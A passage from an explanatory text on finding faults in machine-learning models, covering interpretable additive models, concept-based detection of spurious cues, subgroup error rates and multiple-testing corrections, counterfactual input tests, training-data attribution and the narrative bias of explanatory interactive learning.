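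Their best-known finding goes back to a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a less accurate system that learned rules from the data produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatics home, where their risk would have been much higher.

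The project's researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could simply change the weight for asthma.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 14,199 of these patients, with 46 features. The model was slightly more accurate than a random forest, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846, and asthma again appeared to lower the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower it, perhaps for the same reason. A doctor can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could be less effective, since the terms for wheezing or lung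 disease might then include part of asthma's effect.

This model avoids two of the problems with averaging local explanations. Even a rare condition gets its own graph, and the graph shows exactly what the model calculates. SHAP might also have exposed the asthma effect in a neural network, but with less certainty that its score was correct.

Someone still has to notice when a curve makes no medical sense. In the study with altered income data, most participants missed the artificial jump at age 38, including some who had an additive model's curves. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, advises being suspicious of jumps at round numbers, which almost always come from human behaviour or policy. He adds that the original pneumonia model is right for a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen to patients under current care, and needs repair only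 before doctors use it to choose treatments. The model's graphs do not show which use is intended. Additive models also need features that are meaningful on their own, and single pixels are not.

### Concepts inside a network

For images, researchers look for meaningful features in the network's activations. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) do this for a trained network without retraining it or knowing which cue to look for. They take the images that the network assigns to one class, cut them into patches and record each patch's activations in a late layer. Then they approximate the table of activations A by a product UWᵀ of two smaller, non-negative tables. W contains about ten "concepts", and U gives the strength of each concept in each patch. A person can see what a concept looks like from the patches where it is strongest.

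To find the spurious ones, they use the network's mistakes. For each misclassified image with activations a, they take one step that reduces the loss L:

a′ = a − d ∇ₐL

where d is the size of the step. The weights stay the same, and the researchers check which concepts the step has switched on or off. Suppose the network recognises waterbirds partly by the sea. If it misses a waterbird in a forest, the step tends to add "sea". If it mistakes a landbird on a beach for a waterbird, the step tends to remove "sea". The bird's own features should change less consistently. A concept's bias score is

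S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP)

where E_FN is the net share of missed class members for which the step switches the concept on, and E_FP is the net share of false alarms for which it switches the concept off. With shares of 70 and 60 per cent, the score would be 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts above 0.55.

They tested the method on Waterbirds, where 95 per cent of the training images show the bird against the expected background, and on CelebA, where the network has to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious cue. They then removed the flagged concepts from the activations and measured accuracy on the worst subgroup. As a control, they removed the same number of random concepts.

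| Accuracy on the worst subgroup | Original | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The gain on Waterbirds is large, but the researchers had chosen the threshold of 0.55 partly by looking at which concepts showed backgrounds in that dataset. CelebA is a fairer test because they reused the settings unchanged. There, the results of random removals varied so much (±17.9 points) that the comparison is weak. The flagged concepts also correlated only weakly with gender and seemed to represent the shape and length of hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over too much of the face for a method that works with patches.

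This method proposes and ranks its own candidates, whereas older concept methods could only test concepts a user had named or isolate those that formed a neat segment. It still has difficulty with cues that have no specific location, and it needs labelled mistakes. Waterbirds provides enough of these because some birds appear against the wrong background. But if every arthritic patient in the engineer's test set has a tag and no healthy patient does, the network may make no mistakes that could reveal the tag as a cue.

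## Measuring errors by subgroup and testing altered inputs

The hospital's engineer can look for faults without explaining any predictions. If she knows the correct diagnoses, she can count the network's errors separately for different kinds of X-ray. She can also alter the X-rays, for instance by adding a tag, and count how often the network's answer changes. She doesn't need the diagnoses for this second check. Unlike reading heat maps, both checks give her a rate with a margin of error.

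### Comparing recorded groups

In a known-group comparison, someone divides the test set by a recorded property, such as the patient's sex or the clinic, and calculates the error rate in each part. Dividing by the correct answer as well helps when looking for a spurious cue. The engineer would then have four groups: arthritic knees and healthy knees, each with and without a tag. If the network relies on the tag, it will do badly on untagged arthritic knees and tagged healthy ones.

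Delzer and Bender give an example using Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue that may contain breast cancer. They used images from two hospitals, one of which produces pinker images. They chose 1,000 images so that 98 per cent of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98 per cent of the cancerous tissue came from the other, then trained a ResNet-18 on 800 of them. The network mostly learned to tell the hospitals apart. Its accuracy was 99.0 per cent on the remaining 200 images, but 55.3 per cent on a test set with 1,700 images for each of the four combinations of hospital and tissue type. In the worst of these groups, its accuracy was 9.2 per cent.

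The 200 validation images included only two from each of the two rare combinations of hospital and diagnosis. The reported accuracies imply that the network misclassified both images in one of these groups and no others, which hints at a problem. But two errors in two cases are compatible with a true error rate of 16 to 100 per cent, and the network classified both images in the other rare group correctly.

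### Small groups and many groups

Error rates for larger groups can also be misleading. Suppose the network makes 3 errors on 30 X-rays from one clinic. The observed error rate is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 27 per cent. With 30 errors in 300 X-rays, the interval would run from about 7 to 14 per cent. If the true error rate were 5 per cent everywhere, about a fifth of groups of 30 X-rays would still contain three or more errors.

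The problem gets worse when the engineer checks many groups. If she tests 200 subgroups at the 5 per cent level and no real differences exist, she should expect about 10 false alarms. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, would prevent most of them but make her miss real faults. If she tested only one group of 30, 5 errors would be enough to call its error rate significantly higher than the network's overall rate of 5 per cent. With the significance level divided by 200, she would need 8 errors, an observed error rate of 27 per cent.

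The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

Then it reports the k subgroups with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5 per cent of the reported differences will be false alarms. This suits debugging, because an engineer with 20 leads usually has time to investigate one that turns out to be false.

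These corrections assume that she chose the subgroups before looking at the errors. If she notices that the network failed on several X-rays with metal implants and then calculates the error rate for implants on the same data, the rate will look worse than it is because she picked the group for its errors. She needs to check the rate on new X-rays.

### Subgroups that nobody recorded

Comparing known groups would not have revealed the collapsed lungs that the model missed in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' chest X-rays until a radiologist had recorded which patients had a drain. Automatic subgroup discovery tries to find such groups without these records. The software first turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs lie close together. It then looks for clusters in which the model makes unusually many errors. A person or another model describes what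 the members of each cluster have in common. Domino, for example, uses a model that places images and text in the same space, so it can describe a cluster with the phrases that lie closest to it.

A cluster is of limited use without a description. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that an earlier method by Sohoni and colleagues, which clusters a network's internal representations, labels its groups only by number. The engineer would learn that group 7 has a high error rate but would have to look through its X-rays to find out why.

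Delzer and Bender's experiments with planted cues show how hard it is to find the right groups. They tested SpRAy, which clusters heat maps rather than images, and its results depended on how simple the cue was. It recovered the groups almost perfectly in computer-generated images of squares, where the cue was the brightness of the background. In photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, where the cue was the opacity of a watermark, SpRAy put 30 images into a group that should have contained 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender, the researchers found no usable groups. Other clustering methods probably face similar difficulties.

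Even these results needed a lot of human help. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. The researchers instead drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same groups. The test was severe because the rare groups had only 10 images, but someone debugging a model would want such a method to find rare groups.

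### Altering inputs on purpose

Developers can also write the test cases themselves. CheckList, which Ribeiro and others published in 2020, applies this idea to language. A developer lists what a model should be able to do, such as handle negation, and writes templates that software fills with many different words. For example, a model that rates film reviews should always rate "The acting was not [good/great/convincing]" as negative. The developer can also alter existing reviews in ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing an actor's name, and count how many ratings change. Another option is to add a sentence with a predictable effect, such as "I want my money back", and check that the rating doesn't improve.

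A suite of such tests gives a failure rate for each ability, so the developer can see where a model is weak and whether a new version is better. Ravuru and Srivastava call templates effective for targeted tests but brittle. Sentences from one template are also very similar, so 500 failures may all have the same cause, and the failure rate on templates may differ from the rate on real reviews.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a similar approach as an alternative to feature attribution. Their impossibility theorem doesn't apply to someone who observes the model's outputs directly. They argue that once a user has defined the task precisely, running the model many times can outperform much more complicated attribution methods.

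For the engineer, defining the task means deciding what to change, by how much, and which change in the output would matter. She might put the tag in the upper left corner of a random sample of X-rays and count how many switch from "healthy" to "arthritis". If the true share is p, the margin of error with n X-rays is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

In the worst case, p = 0.5, she needs about 400 X-rays to estimate the share to within 5 percentage points. This number does not depend on the network's size or the number of pixels.

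However, each question needs its own test. Testing a tag in the upper left corner reveals little about the effect of one in the lower right, and two changes can have an effect together that neither has alone. A table with 100 columns has 4,950 pairs of columns, and each pair may need to be tested with several combinations of values. Computers can run these tests quickly, but somebody still has to decide which changes are realistic and which effects would be faults.

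### From a pattern in the data to a fault in the model

Ravuru and Srivastava use language models for much of this work. Their method, also called UNMASK, looks for spurious cues in text classifiers and then tests whether a particular classifier relies on them. The test is needed because a model may not learn every pattern in its training data.

The main task uses MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Earlier research had shown that models exploit two cues in such data. They tend to answer "entailment" when the sentences share many words and "contradiction" when the second sentence contains a negation.

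A language model read batches of examples without their labels and proposed patterns that might serve as cues, such as "the second sentence contains 'no', 'not' or 'never'". It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. The researchers removed faulty and duplicate patterns, leaving 172 of 625. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to test whether each pattern was associated with a label in one part of the data, then checked whether the association held in another part. They kept the ten best.

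Next comes a screening test of the classifier. For a pattern associated with label k, it uses only examples where the pattern is present but k is the wrong answer, and calculates

r_present = P(the model predicts k, given that the pattern is present and the correct label is not k)

If the model relies on negation, it should wrongly call non-contradictory pairs contradictory more often when they contain a negation. A statistical test compares r_present with the corresponding rate in examples without the pattern. All ten patterns passed this test for both classifiers in the study, BERT and a later model of similar design, RoBERTa. But pairs with a negation may differ in other ways, for example by being harder, so a high rate does not prove that the negation caused the errors.

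The last step is a counterfactual test. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern while preserving the correct answer. For instance, it might replace "She did not leave early" with "She stayed until the end". The pattern's own code checks that the pattern is gone, and a language model from another company checks that the correct answer is still the same. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. The effect on one example is

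Δp = p(k | rewritten example) − p(k | original example)

The researchers conclude that the classifier exploits a pattern if removing it lowers the probability of k by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, so a value of 1 means no association.

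| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average drop (points) | BERT exploits it | RoBERTa exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Is" or "there" in the first sentence, "no" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
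| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | No | No |

In all, BERT exploited nine patterns and RoBERTa six, and the results were the same in all three training runs. The test recovered both known cues. It also revealed a difference between the classifiers that the data alone could not have shown, since both learned from the same examples.

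Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last pattern as evidence that a model may not use even a strong association in the data. They are right in general, but this pattern is a poor example. Its average drop of 7.4 points is well above their threshold and close to the drop for negation, so it must have failed the significance test. The pattern occurs in only 1 per cent of contradictions, which probably left few examples to test. "Not exploited" here means that the evidence was too weak, so someone debugging the classifier should keep the pattern on the list. The three patterns that only BERT exploited are better examples, because their measured effects on RoBERTa were below 3 points.

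The researchers also tried the method on film reviews, where they expected it to find nothing. It proposed words such as "stupid" and "superb", which predict the rating for good reason. None of the 13 patterns that occurred often enough to test had a significant effect, and the average change was below 1 percentage point. The classifier may still use the word "stupid", because the rewritten review had to remain negative and GPT-4o presumably replaced the word with another insult. The test shows that the classifier does not depend on one particular wording, which is what a test for a spurious cue should check. However, the researchers tested only one training run of one model.

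The results are harder to interpret for CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns included group names, such as "Muslim" or "black", although the method had no access to the dataset's identity labels. Removing names of ethnic, religious and racial groups lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 52 percentage points. But the largest effect, 67 points, came from removing words such as "idiot". A classifier should respond to insults, and a comment may well become less toxic without them. The software cannot identify which of these patterns are spurious, so a person has to judge them.

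When a comment contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o usually removed them all at once, so the measured effect of one pattern includes the effects of the others. In a stricter test that removed only the pattern in question, nine of the ten patterns still had a significant effect on BERT.

### Separating a cue from what comes with it

Editing one property without changing anything else is difficult. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 rewritten examples by hand and found that 94 had kept the correct label, but they acknowledge that an edit can also change a sentence's style or length. With images, a blacked-out patch can itself distort a network's predictions, as LIME's grey patches do. A pasted tag with unnaturally sharp edges might do the same, so the engineer should also paste in a meaningless patch of the same size and check whether the predictions change just as often.

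Comparisons between recorded groups have a related problem, because the groups usually differ in more than the recorded property. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, studied tests that show photographs of men and women to vision-language models, which process both images and text. The tests ask questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and calculate

gap = P("yes" | photograph of a man) − P("yes" | photograph of a woman)

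The men and women in these photographs appear in different surroundings. In four widely used collections, a simple classifier given a list of the objects in a picture identified the person's gender correctly 71 to 81 per cent of the time. It did somewhat better than chance when given the background alone. So if a model is more likely to label men as selfish, their surroundings may be part of the reason.

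To test this, the researchers altered the surroundings and measured the gap again. Blacking out 10 per cent of the objects changed the measured bias of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20 per cent on average. On one collection, slightly blurring the background changed it by 166 per cent. Altering brightness, which was only weakly related to gender in most collections, mostly changed it by less than 10 per cent.

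These are relative changes, which can look large even when the absolute change is small. A gap that grows from 2 percentage points to 5.3, for example, has changed by about 166 per cent. Blacking out objects may also have affected the models because black boxes look strange, rather than because the objects were missing. But blurring is a milder change, and the small effect of brightness suggests that the models were not just reacting to any alteration. Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a collection in which men and women differ only in gender, and they recommend reporting how much a measured gap changes when the surroundings change. A hospital comparing two clinics could do the same by adjusting the brightness or sharpness of the X-rays.

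### Tracing a gap to the training data

A measured gap does not show where it came from. For models that learn from tables, Pradhan and colleagues developed a system called Gopher, which looks for the part of the training data that contributes most to a gap. Let F be the size of the gap on test data, for example the difference in approval rates between two groups. The system asks how much smaller the gap would be if the model had never seen a subset S of its training data:

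responsibility of S = (F with all the data − F without S) / F with all the data

If removing S and retraining the model would reduce a gap of 20 percentage points to 9, the responsibility of S is 0.55. A negative value means the gap would grow.

Gopher considers only subsets that it can describe with a short rule, such as "women aged 45 or over", because people can understand such rules and faults in data collection often affect a whole category of people. It starts with broad subsets and adds conditions step by step, discarding unpromising branches and subsets below a minimum size. On a table with 20 columns, this still left 2,770 candidates with three conditions and 13,625 with four. Retraining the model without each subset would take too long, so Gopher estimates the effect of removing it with influence functions, which use the model's gradients and curvature to predict how its parameters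 would change. The researchers then retrained the model to measure the true effect of removing each subset that Gopher reported.

On a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, a logistic regression favoured older applicants. Removing women aged 45 or over, who made up 5 per cent of the training data, reduced the age gap by 55 per cent. Removing older men who had repaid all their loans on time, about 6 per cent of the data, reduced it by 36 per cent. On records of police stops in New York, the model predicted whether officers would frisk a person. The top subset contained 17 per cent of the data and accounted for 26 per cent of the racial gap.

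Gopher did less well with a small neural network trained on the Adult income data. Removing each of the top three subsets reduced the gap between men and women by only 12, 11 and 6 per cent respectively, and the influence functions greatly underestimated these effects. Removing all married people, for whom the dataset reports household income, would have nearly eliminated the gap. But they made up about 47 per cent of the data, and Gopher's ranking gave them a low score. A developer who looked only at the top three subsets might therefore have missed the main cause.

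High responsibility also doesn't prove that the records are wrong. The older German customers in these subsets mostly had "low risk" labels, which may be accurate. Removing their records reduces the gap because the model is trained on fewer reliable older borrowers, which might make it less accurate without making it fairer in any useful sense. Developers can use the rule to choose which records to examine.

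Gopher can also find ways to change the subset instead of deleting it. For the older German women, the best change it found was to replace their recorded age and gender with those of younger men, which reduced the gap by 42 per cent. This would be an absurd repair because it falsifies the data, but it shows which columns the gap depends on.

### When the test data has the same bias

All comparisons between groups need examples in which the cue and the correct answer do not match. The engineer has none if every arthritic patient in her test set has a tag and no other patient does. The screening test in UNMASK has the same limitation, because it uses only examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. A counterfactual test would still work, but only if she thinks to test for tags.

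A shared bias also makes it hard to repair a network and to know whether the repair worked. Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods on biased networks like the one that told the hospitals apart. Among these, DFR retrains the last layer on a small set with the same number of images from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. P-ClArC removes the direction in the network's activations that represents the cue, and RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to that direction.

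CFKD, the last method, generates slightly altered images that change the network's prediction. A teacher, in practice a human expert, then judges whether the correct label has changed too. For example, if the only alteration is a bolder watermark but the network now predicts "smiling", the teacher labels the person "not smiling", and CFKD adds the image to the training data with that label. Unlike the other four methods, CFKD doesn't require labels showing which group each image belongs to.

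The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups for some of the tasks. In the "strong" version of a task, the cue nearly determines the answer in both directions. In the "one-sided" version, only one of the four groups is rare. The last row is for a real dataset of ovarian follicles, in which size is a natural cue for maturity.

| Task | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
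|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, strong | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Blond hair, one-sided | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Cancer, strong | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Cancer, one-sided | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD came first in six of nine settings and second in two, but achieved nothing on the one-sided cancer task. Its results also depend on the teacher, for which Delzer and Bender used a network trained on unbiased data instead of a human expert. A hospital with such a network would not need to correct the biased one.

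In these tests, the other four methods used the true group labels, which a hospital would rarely have. They mostly did worse with SpRAy's labels. RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8 to 68.8 per cent, below that of the uncorrected network. In a few cases, a method did better with SpRAy's imperfect labels than with the true ones. The researchers suspect that this is because most of the validation sets contained only two images from each rare group. The measured accuracy in such a group can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so choosing the best version of a network depends largely on chance.

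Larger datasets make repairs easier. Ravuru and Srivastava used their patterns to divide the roughly 269,000 training comments in CivilComments into groups for DFR. BERT's accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, about the same as the 70.1 per cent that earlier researchers had reached with groups labelled by hand. When Ravuru and Srivastava used only the single words most strongly associated with toxicity, accuracy rose only to 64.8 per cent. Those words were all insults, so the groups did not include any of the identities the dataset covers.

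### Choosing what to test

All of these tests require a person or program to propose the right property. UNMASK can only propose cues that it can write as simple rules, which excludes a text's topic or style. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran its first steps on RewardBench2, a collection of good and bad chatbot answers, to find patterns that distinguished the two. In one part of the collection, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significantly associated with whether an answer was good or bad. The researchers note that there may have been no cue, or that their rules may not have been able to express it.

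Local explanations can suggest properties to test that nobody has thought of. When Delzer and Bender clustered heat maps of the tissue images, they expected groups that differed in colour, but one group consisted of images partly covered by a black bar, which came from one of the hospitals and happened to appear only with healthy tissue. In the portraits, the clusters often followed the colour of the background rather than gender. The researchers had planted neither cue and did not test whether the networks relied on them, but adding a black bar or replacing a background would be an easy way to do so.

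The altered images that CFKD generates are also local explanations, because each one shows a change that would have changed the model's answer. If several of them differ from the originals only in the watermark, a person who has never considered watermarks has a good reason to test whether they affect the model's answers.

An explanation used only to suggest a test does not have to be reliable. Suppose a heat map highlights a tag in the corner of an X-ray. An engineer can paste the tag into 400 other images and measure how often the model's diagnosis changes. If the heat map was wrong, she loses an afternoon finding that the diagnoses stay the same.

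## When the model chooses which examples the debugger sees

The engineer can only follow up a suspicious explanation if she reads it, so if she has 10,000 X-rays and time for 100, it matters a lot which 100 she sees. In explanatory interactive learning, software chooses them, usually by picking the inputs the model is least certain about. This saves labelling effort, but it tends to leave out the inputs on which the model is confidently wrong.

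### A loop of explanation and correction

CAIPI, the method proposed in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), builds on active learning, a way to train a model when labels are expensive. In active learning, the software starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool, then repeatedly asks a person to label the example that should improve the model most. CAIPI also shows the person the model's prediction and a reason for it, which ordinary active learning does not. Each round of CAIPI has five steps.

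1. The software selects an unlabelled input, usually one about which the model is uncertain.
2. The model predicts a label, and LIME marks the words or patches that contributed to the prediction.
3. A person checks both. If the label is wrong, she supplies the right one. If the label is right but the explanation marks something irrelevant, she points it out.
4. The software turns this second kind of correction into counterexamples, which are copies of the input with the same label but a different value for the irrelevant part.
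5. The model trains on the enlarged dataset, and the next round begins.

Suppose the engineer objects to the model using the hospital tag in an X-ray of an arthritic knee. The software adds several copies of the X-ray to the training data, all labelled "arthritis", with random pixels in place of the tag. A linear model that must give all the copies the same score has to give the tag zero weight. Other models learn something similar, though less exactly.

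Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on Fashion-MNIST. They put a small patch in a corner of every image, and its shade revealed the label in the training set but was random in the test set. A network trained without corrections reached 48 per cent accuracy. With one counterexample per training image it reached 82 per cent, and with more it exceeded the 85 per cent achieved by an older method that penalises the network's gradients on the irrelevant pixels.

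This experiment skipped the selection step, since the software corrected every training image. It shows that corrections can repair a known fault, but not that the loop would lead anyone to notice the fault. Other experiments included selection, with a simulated annotator whose corrections were always right and complete. Even then, the benefit depended on the model. In one task, two rules fitted all the labels, and corrections had to steer the model towards one of them. The corrections worked well for a classifier that favours few features but had little effect on one that spreads its weight over many.

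There is also some evidence from real experts. Schramowski and colleagues (2020) applied the loop to plant data. According to a later paper by Teso and others, this helped the experts find faults in a model and steer it away from wrong concepts.

Explanations also changed how much people trusted a model in Teso and Kersting's study of 17 undergraduates. The students watched a machine that was supposedly learning to classify tiny black-and-white images by their two top corners. They saw three sessions of five rounds, with the same images and predictions in each session. Without explanations, 35 per cent believed that the machine had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65 per cent when the explanations settled on the two corners, and fell to 12 per cent when they did not. These reactions are sensible, but the students' conclusions would be right only if the five examples they saw were typical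 of the model's behaviour.

### Why the selection avoids confident mistakes

For a yes-or-no question, the usual selection rule picks the input x with the smallest value of

| P(arthritis | x) − P(healthy | x) |

If a tag makes the network 98 per cent certain of arthritis, the gap between its two class probabilities is 0.96. An untagged knee with probabilities of 52 and 48 per cent has a gap of 0.04 and goes to the front of the queue. The engineer might label hundreds of X-rays before she sees a tag. The explanations for those X-rays could accurately show that the network relies on the joint, because without a tag it has nothing else to rely on.

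A tagged but healthy knee that the network labels arthritic with high confidence is an unknown unknown. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives an example of how such errors escape notice: a person checks a photo only when the system is unsure whether it shows a cat. This policy is reasonable as long as more confident answers are more accurate, which they often are.

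The selection rule also makes it harder for the engineer to object to predictions that are right for the wrong reason, which is the step that distinguishes CAIPI from ordinary active learning. The engineer has to see the cue in an explanation before objecting to it. But the more strongly the network relies on a cue, the more confident it tends to be on inputs that contain it, and the later those inputs come up. Strong cues are therefore less likely than weak ones to appear among the uncertain inputs.

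Teso and Kersting worried that active learning gives people little reason to trust a model, because it shows them inputs on which the model is likely to be wrong. Uncertain inputs do make a model look worse than it is if most of its errors are uncertain ones, but they make it look better than it is if most of its errors are confident ones.

### Red clusters that the model never asked about

Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, built a case of the flattering kind. They scattered 941 blue points over a square and put 100 red points into 25 small clusters, arranged in a five-by-five grid. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell the colours apart. Training started with five labelled points, at most three of them red, so at least 22 clusters had no labelled point.

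The classifier was least certain at the edges of the red clusters it had already found, so active learning kept selecting points there. The classifier learned to classify these points well, and a person who read explanations of them would have found little to criticise. But it confidently classified the undiscovered red clusters as blue. After 140 rounds, the selected points were still concentrated around a few known clusters. A rule that also favours typical points did no better, because the red clusters are no denser than their surroundings.

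A fuller paper, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020), calls this problem narrative bias. In its experiments,

narrative bias = F1 on the examples shown − F1 on the test set

F1 combines precision (the share of "red" answers that are right) and recall (the share of red points that the classifier finds) into one number between 0 and 1. Here the researchers average it over both colours, so the rare red points count as much as the blue ones. A positive bias means that the shown examples oversell the model. The paper's formal definition uses losses instead:

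(1/T) Σₜ Lₜ(xₜ) − R_T

where Lₜ(xₜ) is the loss on the example shown in round t and R_T is the expected loss after the last round, T. Because a loss is high when a model is bad, overselling gives a negative number in this formula. All the values below use the F1 version.

As a remedy, Popordanoska and colleagues propose that the supervisor choose the examples. In each round, the software summarises the classifier as a set of rules, usually 5 to 30, taken from a small decision tree. The supervisor looks for a rule that seems wrong and supplies an example that contradicts it. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicts that a patient between 39 and 48 years old with an alkaline phosphatase value above 73 will die. The researchers expect that a doctor could easily judge such a rule.

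They compared this approach with two kinds of active learning and with guided learning, in which a supervisor supplies equal numbers of examples from each class without seeing any explanation. The table shows the results for the red and blue points, averaged over 100 rounds.

| Who chooses the examples | F1 on the test set | Narrative bias |
|---|---|---|
| Software, by uncertainty | 0.52 | 0.34 |
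| Software, by uncertainty and typicality | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Supervisor, without explanations | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Supervisor, with rules | 0.70 | −0.69 |

With rules, the supervisor found most of the red clusters, and the classifier improved a lot. Without them, the supervisor often supplied red points from clusters that the classifier already recognised.

### How much the result supports

The supervisor in this experiment was a program with access to the true labels rather than a person. It usually picked the worst rule and then returned a random mistake that the rule covered. Popordanoska and colleagues also simulated less attentive supervisors, which picked the worst rule less often, and the classifier learned almost as well. But even these supervisors recognised every mistake under the rule they had picked. The study by Kaur and colleagues showed that real people are less reliable.

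The figure of −0.69 is mostly a consequence of this design. If the supervisor shows a mistake in every round, the F1 on the shown examples is zero, so the narrative bias equals minus the test F1. The table fits this almost exactly, as do the results on eight of the paper's 15 real datasets. By this measure, a better classifier automatically gets a lower bias. An accurate account would have a bias near zero, and without the rules, a person who saw only mistakes would badly underestimate the model. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that for their own method, a low value only means that the rules help to find mistakes.

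The positive values also need careful interpretation, because even randomly chosen examples made the classifier look better than it was on these data. A random sample is representative, so the measure itself must contribute to the bias. For example, a classifier that calls every point blue is right on about 90 per cent of random points, but its F1 is only 0.47 because it finds no red ones. If each shown example counts as 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, which seems likely with one example per round, this classifier's narrative bias on a random sample is about 0.43. Some of the 0.30 to 0.34 for active learning therefore reflects the difference between accuracy and F1 rather than the choice of examples. The test F1 and the locations of the selected points are better evidence that active learning missed most of the clusters.

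The researchers used 15 real datasets from a public repository, on subjects such as income, wine and banknotes. With either kind of active learning, the narrative bias was negative on 12 of them, so the examples shown usually made the classifier look worse than it was, as Teso and Kersting had expected. The largest positive value was 0.09. The rule-guided supervisor produced the best classifier, or tied for the best, on eight datasets.

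Popordanoska and colleagues then planted unknown unknowns in the same datasets. They divided each one into 100 clusters, flipped the labels in ten of them and gave the flipped examples 25 times the normal weight. Active learning then had a positive bias on every dataset, but many of the values, including one of 10.26, are far above 1, the largest possible difference between two F1 scores. The calculation probably included the extra weight, so the size of these values is hard to interpret. The rules helped the classifier less than one would expect in a setting designed for them. The rule-guided classifier was best or tied for best on seven of the 15 modified datasets, and on the banknotes it scored 0.77 against 0.85 for active learning.

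A supervisor who works from rules also can't correct what the rules leave out. Suppose each classifier disagrees with its own rules on at most a share ρ of inputs. If she corrects the classifier until its rules match those of a perfect classifier, both can still differ from the shared rules on up to ρ of inputs, so the corrected classifier may be wrong on up to 2ρ. If ρ is 5 per cent, it may be wrong on up to 10 per cent of X-rays.

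The experiments show that truthful explanations of selected inputs can make a model look better than it is, and that this is likely when the model makes whole groups of confident errors. They do not show that this happens often, so it should not be taken as typical of active learning. But a debugger usually cannot tell from the selected examples alone whether it is happening.

### Paying people to find confident errors

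People can also search for such errors without the model's help. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid workers to submit inputs that they expected a model to get wrong. The reward grew with the size of the failure, so workers earned more for a confident error than for an uncertain one. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge that used the same idea and rewarded participants for finding pictures in a large photo collection that current image classifiers misclassified.

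This approach lets people contribute inputs the developer doesn't have. For example, if the engineer's own pool has no untagged images of arthritic knees, a colleague at another hospital could send her some. But the approach depends on the searchers' imagination, and they may submit many versions of the same failure. Because they look only for errors, the number they find doesn't show how common such errors are.

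*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives the searchers a starting point. Its method learns simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, then shows a worker one rule and challenges her to find an example that meets the rule's conditions but has a different label. The setup resembles the rule-guided supervisor, but its aim is to find errors rather than to retrain the model in every round.

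### Searching among confident predictions

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues let software choose the inputs but reverse the usual rule, selecting only inputs on which the model is confident. A person then gives the true label of each one. The method needs no access to the model's internals or its training data. It assumes that confident errors come in groups because they result from gaps in the training data. For instance, if all the dogs in that data are black and none of the cats are, the model may call every white dog a cat.

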